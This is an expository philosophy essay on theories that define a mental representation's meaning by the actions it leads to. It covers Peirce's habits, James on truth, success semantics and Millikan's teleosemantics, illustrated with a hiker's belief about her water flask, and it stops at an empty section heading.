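# Defining the meaning of a mental representation by the actions it leads to, and the problems with that account

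## The idea that a thought means what it leads an agent to do

A mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something, usually something outside it. Cognitive scientists use such states to explain how a bird finds its food stores again or how a driver gets home. Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives them their meaning. According to one family of theories, a thought gets its meaning from what it leads an agent to infer and do. The idea goes back at least to the American pragmatists of the nineteenth century, and several quite different theories have developed from it or alongside it.

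Suppose a hiker, Nora, believes there is water in her flask. If minds are part of the physical world, her belief is a physical state, presumably a pattern of activity in her brain. The pattern consists of cells and electrical charges, and the flask is in her pack. Yet the pattern is about the flask, and it is right or wrong depending on what the flask contains. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, notes that sentences are also physical things with ordinary causes, either ink marks or vibrations in the air, and yet are true or false.

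The word "water" on a label means water because people read it that way. This explanation does not work for Nora's brain, since reading is itself something that minds do. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, uses the example of a thermometer. The thoughts of the person who reads it can settle what the height of the column means, but if every thought needed a reader with further thoughts, the explanation would never end. So it seems that some states must have meaning without anyone interpreting them, although Ryder allows that some philosophers would reject this step.

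The content of a thought is what it represents; the content of Nora's belief is that there is water in the flask. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, here the pattern of neural firing. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that one can talk about a vehicle without taking a stand on which content it carries or whether it carries any. A belief also has a truth condition, which is the way the world must be for the belief to be true. If the flask is empty, Nora's belief misrepresents the world. A disposition is a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances, whether or not they arise. Nora is disposed to unscrew the flask when thirsty, and she has this disposition even while asleep in her tent.

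### Causes, effects and four demands

An explanation of what ties the vehicle to the flask can start from the causes of Nora's belief or from its effects. The causes might be that she filled the flask at a spring or heard it slosh. Because of the belief, she reaches for the flask when her mouth is dry, walks past a stream without stopping, and concludes that her pack will be lighter by evening. Causal theories of content start from a state's causes, while an action-based account defines content wholly or mainly by the state's effects on inference and behaviour. Four demands are useful for judging theories of either kind.

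A theory of mental representation should identify the specific content of a thought. If Nora believes that there is water in the flask, the theory should distinguish this from believing only that there is some liquid in it. Ryder gives the example of someone who recognises a tuba but may have no idea what a brass instrument is, even though whatever signals the presence of a tuba also signals the presence of a brass instrument. Defining content by its effects leaves a similar ambiguity, because Nora would do much the same things if she believed only that the flask held something drinkable. Ryder tests theories against the thoughts people ordinarily attribute to themselves and others. If a theory implies that these attributions are usually badly wrong, it is either false or about something else, unless it convincingly explains the error. According to Ryder, every existing theory has faced this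 objection, and for strong reasons.

A theory of meaning must also allow for mistakes. Martínez shows how easily a theory can rule them out, using a toy theory that nobody has held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose the slosh of lamp oil would have caused Nora's belief just as well as the slosh of water. On the toy theory, her belief then means "water or lamp oil", so she is right even when the flask is full of oil. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A theory based on effects looks more promising at first, since Nora will act the same way whether or not her belief is true. She lifts the flask to her lips, and that action suits a world with water in the flask even when there is only oil. But the theory has to explain what makes an action suit one situation rather than another, without assuming what the belief means.

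The third demand is that two agents should be able to share a content. Nora's friend Ben, a chemist, also believes that there is water in the flask, but he would draw conclusions that would never occur to her. Ryder asks whether a sighted person, a blind person, a robot, a chimpanzee and a dog could all believe that a certain stop sign is red, and finds it unclear which of the differences between them are differences in content. If every effect of a thought counts towards its content, hardly any two agents will agree or disagree about anything, so the theorist has to say which effects count. Shea reports little success in finding a set of inferences that most users of a given concept share and that distinguishes that concept from others.

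Finally, content should help to explain behaviour. People say that Nora reached for the flask because she believed there was water in it. Yet Shea points out that, on the usual picture, a complete causal account of her nerves and muscles would not mention water. Shea argues that content adds a connection with the surroundings, by showing how that sort of inner arrangement gets a task done in the agent's environment. This demand is especially awkward for action-based accounts, for reasons that are easier to see once a specific version of the idea has been set out.

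### Peirce on belief as a habit

The classic version comes from the American scientist and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*. Logic books of the time recognised familiarity with an idea and the ability to define it as two grades of clearness. Peirce added a third, based on a theory of what thinking is for. In this theory, thinking starts when we doubt something and stops when we reach a belief. He meant this to cover even trivial cases, such as a tram passenger who hesitates between paying with a nickel and with five coppers. He wrote that a belief is something we are aware of, that it ends doubt, and that it establishes in us a rule of action, or habit.

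For Peirce, the habit a belief produces determines which belief it is. If two supposed beliefs settle the same doubt by producing the same rule of action, he counts them as one belief, however different they feel, just as a tune remains the same in another key. He therefore concludes that "what a thing means is simply what habits it involves".

The account has to include what a thought would lead an agent to do in possible circumstances, because people with different beliefs can behave the same way in actual ones. For example, a flask might sit unopened in a shared pack all day while Nora thinks it holds water and Ben thinks it holds stove fuel. Neither touches it, so their conduct is the same although their beliefs differ. Peirce allowed for such cases by holding that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead us to act in any circumstances that could possibly occur, "no matter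 how improbable they may be". If Ben's sleeve caught fire, Nora would grab the flask to put it out and Ben would try to stop her, so their habits differ even if the sleeve never catches fire. Conduct also depends on how confident someone is. In an early manuscript, Peirce remarks that he would pay less for a policy from an insurance company that he thought might fail.

The 1878 paper is inconsistent about unrealised circumstances, though. A few pages later Peirce considers a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. He says it would not be false to call that diamond soft, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact, only of how best to arrange the facts. If that were right, it is hard to see how an imaginary fire could settle what Nora believes. Peirce later changed his mind. Schmidt (2020), in *Peirce's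 Maxim of Pragmatism*, collects 61 of his formulations, including a 1905 statement that possibility is sometimes real. Schmidt also quotes a 1907 manuscript in which Peirce denies that any number of actual happenings can exhaust a "would-be". Action-based accounts need this later view, because many beliefs never make a difference to what anyone does.

Peirce also revised his view of awareness. *What Pragmatism Is* (Peirce, 1905) describes belief as a lasting habit of mind that is mostly unconscious, which makes it easier to apply the account to mental states the agent never notices.

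### The pragmatic maxim, and James on truth

The 1878 paper is famous for a different principle. To get clear about an object, Peirce advised that we consider which effects of possible practical relevance we take it to have. Our conception of those effects is our whole conception of the object. To call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it, and to call it heavy is to say that it will fall if nothing holds it up. This maxim would explain the concept of water by what water does when someone pours, heats or drinks it, whereas the claim about habits identifies Nora's belief by what Nora, the thinker, would do.

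Peirce thought that the claim about habits led to the maxim, and he argued for this using wine as an example. On his account, to believe that something is wine is to be ready to act towards it according to the qualities one takes wine to have. All action is concerned with what affects the senses, so by "wine" we can mean only something with certain effects on the senses. One could well accept his account of belief but reject his conclusion about meaning. Perhaps Nora's habits settle what her belief is about, and it is about a substance with a hidden nature that goes beyond any effect on her senses.

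Schmidt reads Peirce as caring most about the thinker's conduct. On this reading, the meaning of a concept is a rule for an agent, of the form "if result R is intended under conditions C, perform act A." One such rule is to tip the flask to relieve thirst on the trail. Many scholars have instead read Peirce's maxim as yielding predictions about the object, such as that water would come out if someone tipped the flask. Schmidt considers this second reading incomplete rather than wrong, because the prediction is true if and only if the rule will never conflict with experience.

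Peirce's mature doctrine was narrower than a general theory of mental content. By Schmidt's account, it covered concepts that arguments about fact can depend on, such as hard and soft, but not red and blue. Only deliberate, self-controlled conduct counted, so reflexes did not. Peirce also conceded in 1905 that the doctrine gave no meaning to proper names or other labels for individuals. This matters for the flask example because Nora's belief is about this particular flask, not an identical one in a shop window.

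William James, the psychologist and philosopher who popularised pragmatism, changed the doctrine when he restated it. In *What Pragmatism Means*, James (1907) included in our conception of an object the sensations we should expect from it as well as the reactions we should prepare. Peirce objected, in a manuscript that Schmidt reproduces, that an experience is a single event and that no collection of single events can be the meaning of a general concept, whereas a habit is already general.

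The second and larger change came in a companion lecture, *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, where James (1907) offered a theory of what it is for an idea to be true. He held that true ideas are the ones we can verify, and that we verify an idea by letting it guide us successfully through experience. For example, a starving man lost in the woods finds a cow-path, thinks of a house at the end of it, follows the path and saves himself. For James, saying that the man's thought is useful because it is true means the same as saying that it is true because it is useful.

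Critics took James to be licensing any belief that is pleasant to hold, which he called a slander. He meant what is expedient in the long run and on the whole, constrained by the senses and by everything else one already accepts. Nora's comforting belief that her flask is full therefore doesn't count as true once she tips the flask and nothing comes out. Even on this fairer reading, James was explaining what makes a belief true, not what makes it the belief that there is water in the flask. An action-based theorist can hold that Nora's habits determine the content of her belief, while its truth depends on whether there is water in the flask. Peirce renamed his own doctrine "pragmaticism", a word he considered "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers", and denied ever having taught that a conception "is to be tested by its practical effects".

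### From habits to contents

The difficulty about explaining behaviour remains even without James's theory of truth. *Awareness of Belief* (Butterfill, 2001) gives the example of Molly, who wants to stay dry, believes that taking an umbrella will keep her dry, and takes one. A natural explanation is that the belief leads her to take an umbrella, and not to call a taxi, because it is the belief that an umbrella will keep her dry. But if the belief has that content only because it rationally leads to taking an umbrella, the explanation is circular. Butterfill compares a traveller who can follow a map of Bielefeld but does not know why following it works. Telling this traveller that the map represents Bielefeld does not help if "represents" just means that following the map gets people where they want to be.

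Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Butterfill needs to show only that the explanation loses some of its depth, and adds that some pragmatists openly accept this. In the account's defense, a habit covers far more than the act it explains. Anyone who learns that Nora reached for the flask because she believes there is water in it also learns what she would do if a sleeve caught fire or a friend fainted, so the explanation is informative. But Molly's case calls for a reason why taking the umbrella was the right thing for her to do, and this kind of information may not provide one.

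A bigger problem is that Peirce didn't explain how a habit determines a content. A habit is an open-ended list of things that someone would do in different cases, while a content is a single condition, such as that there is water in the flask. What Nora would do also depends on what she wants. If she were saving the water for Ben, she would leave the flask alone. Four later theories offer different ways to get from the list to the condition.

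In success semantics, which descends from Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. Drinking from the flask will relieve Nora's thirst if there is water in it, so the belief she acts on is that there is water in the flask. In teleosemantics, content depends on a function that a state acquired through selection or learning. In most versions, it depends mainly on the consumer, which is the mechanism that uses the state to produce a response, and on how the world had to be for such responses to do their job. Inferential role semantics ties content to the pattern of perceptions, inferences and actions around a thought. Nora thinks there is water in the flask because she hears sloshing, and she concludes from this thought that she has something to drink. Interpretationists start from her behaviour as a whole, and hold that she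 has the belief if attributing it to her, together with suitable desires, makes the best sense of what she does.

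## Success semantics: a belief means the condition under which acting on it works

Success semantics derives the truth condition of Nora's belief from her habits by asking when the actions they lead to would work. The idea first appears in Frank Ramsey's opening half of a symposium, *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. One could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey suggested that its behaviour is tied to poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken is missing a meal. More generally, if some actions are useful if and only if p, Ramsey thought one might call those actions a belief that p, which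 is true if p.

Ramsey did not offer this as a theory of every belief. He thought an exact analysis would be very difficult even for the chicken, and he immediately turned to beliefs that people express in words or other symbols. In his last paragraph he returned to pragmatism. He took its essence to be that a sentence's meaning depends on the actions that asserting it would lead to, or more vaguely on its possible causes and effects. He wrote that he felt certain of this, "but of nothing more definite."

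In 1990 the philosopher Jamie Whyte gave a more definite account. He held that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees the success of any action that the belief would cause in combination with a desire. An action succeeds, in his sense, if it fulfils that desire. If there is water in the flask, Nora's belief that there is will lead her to do things that get her what she wants, whether she wants to drink, cook or put out a fire. Whyte treated the belief as a state inside her, whereas Ramsey had identified the chicken's belief with its behaviour. Whyte also applied the principle to all beliefs, which Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, considers a radical departure from Ramsey.

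The principle allows for false beliefs. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of someone who sees a cat on a dark night, takes it for a dog and offers it dog food. The offer would have pleased the animal if it had been a dog, so the person's belief is that the animal is a dog, which is false.

Success semantics differs from James's theory of truth. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that Ramsey's principle explains how a belief comes to have a truth condition and leaves open what truth itself is. The principle also covers everything the belief would lead to, so a single lucky success doesn't show that the belief is true. In an example from González de Prado Salas (2018), *Still Unsuccessful*, a traveller wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch runs an hour fast.

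Uncertain beliefs are harder to explain this way. Someone who thinks there is a fifty per cent chance of rain may stay at home to avoid risking a wet picnic, and staying at home achieves that whether or not it rains. Dokic and Engel therefore restrict the principle to full belief. They hold that a belief must have a content before anyone can assign it a degree, and that the content comes from what the person would do if fully convinced.

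### Isolating one belief

The principle fails when applied to one belief at a time, because nobody acts on a single belief alone. Nora reaches for the side pocket of her pack partly because she thinks the flask is there. If she left the flask at the hut, her true belief about what it contains will not get her a drink. Whyte therefore started with whole sets of beliefs, and Shojaeenejad works through Whyte's method using the example of a bakery.

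Suppose someone wants bread. One of their inner states, which we can call B1 because we don't yet know its meaning, combines with several others to make them go to a shop near their home. They will get bread if the shop is a bakery, it is open when they arrive, bread costs about three dollars and they have three dollars to spend. The theorist takes this whole condition as the combined meaning of B1 and the other states, without yet working out which part belongs to each.

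Suppose the same person wants to learn how to bake bread. B1 now combines with two different states, and the person calls a friend. The call succeeds if the shop is a bakery, the friend works there, and people who work in bakeries know more than most about bread recipes. The success conditions for the trip and the call share only one requirement, that the shop is a bakery. The theorist repeats the comparison for every possible set of beliefs that includes B1 and could lead to action. Whatever is common to all the success conditions is the content of B1. Nanay likens this to solving simultaneous equations, in which the same unknown appears in several equations. Whyte suggested that the method could also be applied to concepts. If a component occurs in many beliefs whose truth conditions share only the bakery, that component refers to the bakery.

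On this method, Nora and Ben could also have beliefs with the same content even if they act very differently, because the common factor in the success of his actions may be the same as in hers.

### The circle of belief and desire

Success semantics takes the content of desires for granted. The trip to the shop counts as a success because the person wanted bread, and a naturalistic theory has to explain what makes an inner state a desire for bread. The obvious answer is that a desire's content is what the actions it causes would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. This is circular, because the theory already uses desires to interpret beliefs.

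Philosophers have a respectable way to define several things at once. They write out everything a theory claims about those things, replace their names with variables, and assert that there are states related in that way. A belief that the shop is a bakery is then whichever state occupies a certain place in this network of relations. D. H. Mellor, who defended his own version of success semantics, accepted this kind of joint definition. Rumfitt (2016), in *Tempered Pragmatism*, reports Mellor's view that beliefs, desires and actions are no more suspect for being definable together than Newtonian force and mass are.

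The comparison with Newton seems too generous. Force and mass are jointly tied to acceleration, which one can measure without a prior grasp of either. Beliefs and desires are jointly tied to success, and success is the fulfilment of a desire. Replacing the names of the states with variables leaves the words "true" and "fulfils" where they were. All the definition then requires is two kinds of state that together cause behaviour, where the behaviour would fulfil a state of one kind if the state of the other kind were true. Many assignments of content meet that requirement. Nora lifts the flask to her lips because of a belief and a desire, and lifting it would work if she wanted water and the flask held water. It would work just as well if she wanted a mouthful of sand and the flask held sand. (Interpretationists face rival belief-desire pairs of this kind too.)

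### Desires that define themselves

Whyte's response, in a 1991 paper, was to find some desires whose content does not depend on any belief. Chandler (2006) reconstructs the proposal in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*. A desire causes an action, the action causes an outcome, and the outcome ends the desire, which makes the agent more likely to act the same way when the desire returns. The desire is for the outcome that ends it and reinforces the action in this way. For example, someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge, eats some and stops wanting it, and is then more likely to go to the fridge the next time they want chocolate.

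The effect on later behaviour is essential. As Chandler notes, a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition, but neither encourages anyone to repeat the experience. Whyte knew that the definition could not cover every desire. For example, someone who wants to be cremated will not be around to learn from being cremated. He hoped to use what he called basic desires to interpret some beliefs, and then use those beliefs to interpret the remaining desires.

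Even his basic desires, which included the desires to possess cherries and to eat them, did not fit the definition. If a woman wants to possess cherries and someone slips a few into her handbag, she has what she wanted. But if she never notices, her desire persists and she learns nothing. Another woman wants to eat only genuine cherries, because she thinks they are healthier, but cannot tell them from imitations. If she eats a plate of imitations, her desire ends and she goes back to the same seller, although she has not had what she wanted.

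Whyte replied that the definition should describe what happens in normal conditions. He could not define normal conditions as those in which the desired outcome is the one that ends the desire, since that would presuppose the desire's content. He also could not appeal to what usually happens, because what usually happens can be a mistake. He instead defined the content of a basic desire as the outcome that would continue to end and reinforce the desire however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, the woman would find the cherries in her bag and reject the imitations.

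The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that this is circular, because we have to know what people want before we can decide what would improve their perception. Whyte could try to avoid the circularity by counting any increase in the ability to tell things apart as an improvement, since that standard does not mention desires. But it would include abilities that are irrelevant to the desire in question or that change it. How the woman would behave if she could tell subatomic particles apart has no bearing on whether she wants cherries, and a more refined palate might make her want only cherries of one exact acidity. To exclude such cases, the theorist needs to know what she wanted to begin with, so I think a modified form of Hattiangadi's objection still holds.

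Chandler found a separate problem with the plan to start from basic desires and work outwards. Suppose thirst is a basic desire and a certain belief combines with it to cause drinking. If the belief combines with no other desire, the theorist cannot use it to interpret another desire. Whyte's principle defines a belief's truth condition by the fulfilment of *any* desire the belief could serve, so if the belief does combine with other desires, the theorist must already know their fulfilment conditions, which are what the theorist was hoping to discover.

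### Starting from sensations

Shojaeenejad's repair begins with simpler desires for sensations, such as an urge for a cherry-like taste, for scratching, or for a pain to stop. The sensation ends the urge and reinforces whatever led to the sensation, whether or not the agent forms a belief about having it. This resolves the cherry cases. Unnoticed cherries in a handbag don't fulfil the urge because they produce no taste, but imitation cherries do because they taste right. Infants and voles presumably have urges of this kind without reflecting on them. An adult can even be wrong about her own urges, thinking she craves genuine cherries and then finding that imitations satisfy the craving equally well.

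The rest of the theory is built in levels. The lowest representations combine directly with urges for sensations, and their content is the condition under which the resulting behaviour would fulfil those urges. Desires at the next level get their content from what they would lead the agent to bring about if those lowest representations were correct. These desires help to fix the content of further beliefs, and so on indefinitely. This approach also seems to answer Chandler, because a belief at each level depends only on desires that the theorist has already interpreted, not on every desire it could serve.

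The drawback is that the simplest representations have coarse contents. An agent may represent that there is something small, round and red in front of her and that it will taste a certain way. She is wrong if it is a painted rock, so mistakes are possible even at this level. But nothing at this level distinguishes a cherry from a perfect imitation. If someone moved her brain to a vat and connected it to a computer that answered the same motor commands with the same sensations, her simplest representations would be right or wrong about features of the program. To care about the difference, she would need thoughts about what causes her experiences. How an agent could get from urges for sensations to such thoughts is still a large open question, since Nora's belief about water is not a belief about a watery taste.

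It is also unclear whether sensations lack content. If a pain in the foot represents damage there, the account's foundation already includes content that needs explaining. A success semanticist could leave the content of sensations to a causal theory and explain only beliefs and desires. Alternatively, the pain might represent damage in the foot because it prompts the agent to grasp her foot, which would relieve the pain if the damage were there. The definitions would then depend on each other again. This seems less damaging than the original circle, because one can describe how an urge ends and is reinforced without mentioning what anything means.

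### Unnoticed obstacles

Another objection is that, even if the desires cause no trouble, an action can fail when all the beliefs behind it are true. Suppose Nora correctly believes that she poured water into her flask this morning, but she hasn't noticed that the flask has a hole in it. When she tries to drink, she goes thirsty. González de Prado Salas uses a flask like this to illustrate an argument that Robert Brandom published in 1994. Comparing sets of beliefs does not help here, because it was meant for actions that fail because one belief in the set is false.

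Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. So Nora believes this too, and the hole makes her belief false. Nanay objects that this answer fails on either of two ways of understanding such beliefs. If they are beliefs that people need in order to be motivated, Nora may not have one, because she need only lack the belief that something will stop her. People also attempt things that they merely think have a chance of working, and the truth of that thought does not guarantee success. If they are instead defined as whatever beliefs would guarantee success if they were true along with the others, the principle is true whatever the other beliefs are about, and Nanay concludes that it is empty.

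Mellor's version faces a similar dilemma. In his main example, he walks to a pub because he wants a cider and believes that the pub is open. He claimed that the pub's being open is necessary and sufficient for getting the cider "in its circumstances", meaning given everything else on which the outcome depends. Rumfitt points out that this is trivial if the circumstances are simply those in which he gets a cider if and only if the pub is open. If they are instead those in which the belief and the desire are each necessary, and together sufficient, for the walk, Rumfitt argues that the claim is false. These circumstances are rather special, since they exclude cases in which he would have walked there anyway for the exercise. More importantly, his reasons for walking don't determine what he will find. The belief and the desire could still be necessary and sufficient for the walk on a day when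 the pub is open but has run out of cider.

Dokic and Engel defend the principle in unqualified form against John Perry's complaint that it requires people to have too many beliefs. A person who reaches for a glass of water would apparently need a belief that gravity is at its usual strength, since in space the water would fly into her face. Dokic and Engel reply with an analogy to perception. Someone who sees that it is raining is in a position to know that her eyes are working, although she has probably not thought about it. Similarly, someone who lifts a glass is in a position to know that nobody has glued it to the table. She knows this implicitly, in the sense that if she formed the belief, her experience of lifting the glass would justify it. An agent's beliefs can therefore exclude every obstacle without her having to think about each one.

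González de Prado Salas accepts all this but replies that it does not help with cases of failure. Lifting the glass shows that it was not stuck, but a failed attempt to lift it justifies at most the true belief that something was in the way. To save the principle, Dokic and Engel need the agent to have a *false* belief whenever an action fails, and their account supplies implicit knowledge only when the action succeeds. I find this criticism decisive against their version. They could say that they meant to describe only agents who succeed, but then Nora's leaking flask remains a counterexample.

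González de Prado Salas also has a more general argument, which applies even if agents do represent the absence of every obstacle. He thinks Nanay is too quick to call the principle empty, because one could still learn what a belief is about by comparing different actions. But the comparison may never isolate the belief's content. For example, the belief that the water in a pot is boiling might lead a cook to add pasta, which will fail if the pasta is rotten. It might also lead her to calibrate a thermometer to 100 °C, which will fail if the water is very salty but not if the pasta is rotten. Comparing the two actions removes the state of the pasta and the amount of salt from the belief's content. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, and so would someone knocking over the pot a second later. Each further action may remove one shared condition but leave others.

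When an agent uses a representation for only a few purposes, as a young child or an animal does, many irrelevant conditions will be common to all of them. Adults' dispositions are limited too. Someone in the eleventh century probably had no dispositions that involved chairs in the absence of gravity, but this is no reason to think that their beliefs about chairs were partly about gravity. We could imagine adding to the person's dispositions, but different additions would yield different contents, and the theory gives no way to choose between them.

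One possible remedy is to remove from a belief's meaning whatever *every* action requires, such as the absence of hostile wizards. González de Prado Salas considers a version that compares actions based on the belief with actions based on other beliefs. This may leave in some conditions that should be removed, because an obstacle can affect every action based on one belief and no action based on another. It may also remove too much, because part of what the belief is about may matter to the other actions too.

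### Weakening the link between truth and success

Simon Blackburn gave up the claim that truth guarantees success. On his account, a true belief is what explains success when success is no accident. He stated this for the parts of beliefs, holding that a part refers to a thing if and only if actions that depend on that part typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about that thing. The hole in Nora's flask is no longer a problem for the account, because her failure to drink is not a success that needs explaining.

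An action's success depends on many things. A bird catches an insect partly because of where the insect is and partly because of the state of the air. If both conditions hold whenever the bird succeeds, comparing its successes will not show which of them it represents. Blackburn might say that only the insect belongs in the explanation. González de Prado Salas answers that this depends on who is asking, since a student of aerodynamics will mention the air and may leave out the insect's path. He does not claim to have refuted Blackburn, but the theory does seem to rely on the explainer's interests, which a naturalistic account of content should not need to do.

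Nanay weakens the link in another way, returning to simple cases like Ramsey's chicken. He applies success semantics only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To grasp an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight in a way that directs her hand. Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs, using a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and try to throw a basketball into a basket. They miss at first, then learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. Nanay says that throughout this relearning they see the basket in front of them and their beliefs about where it is stay the same. Whatever guides the throw must have changed, so it was not one of those beliefs.

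For these states, Nanay asks only that being correct should make success more likely:

P(success | the representation is correct) > P(success | the representation is incorrect)

This must hold whatever else is going on in the person's mind. A belief that there are cookies in the cupboard fails this test, because it helps only if the person is right about where the cupboard is. A correct representation of an apple also helps with smaller actions, such as reaching towards it, so Nanay identifies the content with whatever raises the chance of success of the largest action that the representation helps in this way. The apple may still explode when touched, but that is no longer an objection. On this account, a woman needs the same pragmatic representation to slap Archibald Leach as to slap Cary Grant (Leach was Grant's original name), because the movement is the same. Nanay readily accepts this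 consequence and leaves it to her beliefs to represent who the man is.

González de Prado Salas tests the proposal on a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. Suppose the frog represents the fly as being at a certain spot and aims there. The shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is at that spot than if it is not. It is also more likely to succeed if the fly is in the northern hemisphere, assuming the frog is there too. And it is more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of the spot than if it is somewhere else in the universe, because a gust of wind might carry the tongue that way. All three conditions pass the test, even though the first and third cannot both be true.

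Choosing the condition that most raises the probability of success does not help. If the frog represents the fly only as somewhere within a small region, but tends to aim for the middle, its chances are best when the fly is exactly in the middle, which is more precise than anything the frog represents. Its chances improve further if there is also no wind and no falling leaf in the way. If the content includes the absence of every such obstacle, correctness guarantees success, which contradicts the idea that it only makes success more likely.

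I think these cases show that Nanay has found a property of correct representations, but not one from which we can tell what they represent. The cases also matter for the repair that starts from sensations. Shojaeenejad answers Brandom's objection by combining Whyte's comparison of sets with Nanay's idea that accuracy raises the probability of success, but this still requires a way to choose among the many conditions that raise that probability. Some philosophers look for a way to choose in the history of the mechanism, asking which conditions explain why selection favoured it. González de Prado Salas suspects that the problem of background conditions will arise there too.

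### Whether true beliefs can still explain success

Even if a success semanticist solved all these problems, another would remain. People often explain success by truth, as when they say that Nora quenched her thirst because she was right about the flask. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* notes that success semantics reverses this order and explains the truth of a belief by the success of actions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has raised the worry that, if a belief is true when the condition for success holds, then saying that Nora succeeded because her belief was true seems to mean only that she succeeded because the condition for her success held. The puzzle about Molly and her umbrella is similar, but it concerns why someone performed an action rather than why the action worked.

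The explanation still has some substance for a single action. It combines the fact that Nora is in a state whose actions work when there is water in the flask with the fact that there was water in it. The first fact does not follow from one successful drink because, like one of Peirce's habits, it covers far more than the act it explains. The second is an ordinary fact about the flask, and Nora could have been wrong about it.

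People with true beliefs tend to get what they want. This seems to be a fact about the world, and one might expect a theory of mind to explain it. For a success semanticist, though, the pattern holds largely because of how beliefs get their contents. Dokic and Engel welcome this and describe the relation between truth and success as internal. Anyone who regards the pattern as a discovery will want something other than success to determine what beliefs are about.

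## Teleosemantics and signalling: meaning set by the user of a signal

Teleosemantics also bases meaning on the conditions under which actions succeed, but it includes only the successes that explain why the mechanism behind an action exists. Most versions share a historical view of functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and that is why animals still have hearts.

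The philosopher Ruth Millikan has defended the best-known version of the theory since 1984. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes the proper function of a type of thing as whatever it has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. An item can fail to perform its function, and may even fail most of the time. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping dirt out of the eye, although it may go off uselessly many times for each time it does so. A function also need not be what a thing first evolved for. Bar-On, in *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, summarises a later book in which Millikan uses the example of the anhinga, a bird that spreads its wings over the water so that their shadow makes minnows easier to see. Wings did not evolve for this, but casting shadows is now one of their functions because the bird's way of fishing depends on it.

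### Producers and consumers

For Millikan, a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the theory with beavers. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The function of diving is to get them away from danger. When diving after a splash helped beavers survive in the past, and so helped preserve the habit, it did so because there was danger near the splash when it happened. On Millikan's theory, the relation between splashes and the world that explains these successes determines what a splash means, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time.

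The place and time of a splash count as part of the signal, so a splash in a new pond tomorrow would mean danger in that pond tomorrow. Honeybee dances work the same way but have more parts that vary. The direction and length of a bee's run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. Because the correspondence follows a rule, a dance has content even if no bee has used its combination of direction and length before.

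This gives the theory a simple account of error. If a falling branch startles a beaver into slapping the water, the other beavers dive when there is no danger. The splash still means "danger", because falling branches play no part in explaining why beavers still dive when they hear one. On the toy causal theory, it would mean "danger or falling branch". Most splashes could be false alarms and still mean "danger", provided that the true ones were useful enough to sustain the habit of diving. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys' alarm calls, and holds that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines its truth condition.

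In Nora, the producer is the set of mechanisms that forms beliefs, and the consumer is the set that uses them to make decisions. Millikan argues that selection can give Nora's belief a function even though none of Nora's ancestors had a belief about this flask. Her example is the chameleon, whose skin has a mechanism for matching its surroundings. If a chameleon sits on a strangely coloured rock and turns a shade that no chameleon has turned before, the new shade still has the function of hiding it. Similarly, Nora's belief has the function of helping her decision-making to satisfy her desires. For it to do this in the way that beliefs have generally done it, there must be water in the flask.

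Unlike success semantics, Millikan's theory does not require true beliefs to guarantee success. A hole in the flask may leave Nora thirsty without making any of her beliefs false. Teleosemantics also offers a way out of the circle of belief and desire. On Papineau's theory, a desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to favour that desire, so we can say what a desire is for without first interpreting beliefs. He then defines the content of beliefs by the satisfaction of desires, roughly as Whyte did. But many desires have no suitable history. Somebody may want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which no ancestor can have wanted, or want the weather to be sunny, which wanting cannot bring about. Papineau could reply that people build such desires out of concepts that got their content from simpler desires and beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this reply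 has yet to be worked out in detail.

### Signals that describe and direct

Nora's belief describes the world, and her desire for water directs her to act. Millikan argues that some representations do both at once, and names them pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. It performs this function properly only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes the situation. The two contents are different, and the call can fail on either one, since there may be no food or the chicks may not come.

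Millikan assumes that the chicks go to the food when they hear the call, without first forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting their desire to eat and inferring that they should go. The call is therefore not a belief and a desire joined together. A purely descriptive state demands more of the animal, which can't use it without combining it with a goal. Nora's belief about the flask is a belief rather than a more elaborate food call because she can use it to drink, to put out a fire or to help a friend.

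Ward (2026) sets a stricter standard for directive representation, requiring a directive state to help bring about an outcome without being tied to any one behaviour. We call a state directive to explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions vary. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive representations much more sparingly, and a call that can only make chicks walk towards it may not qualify.

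### The frog and the fly

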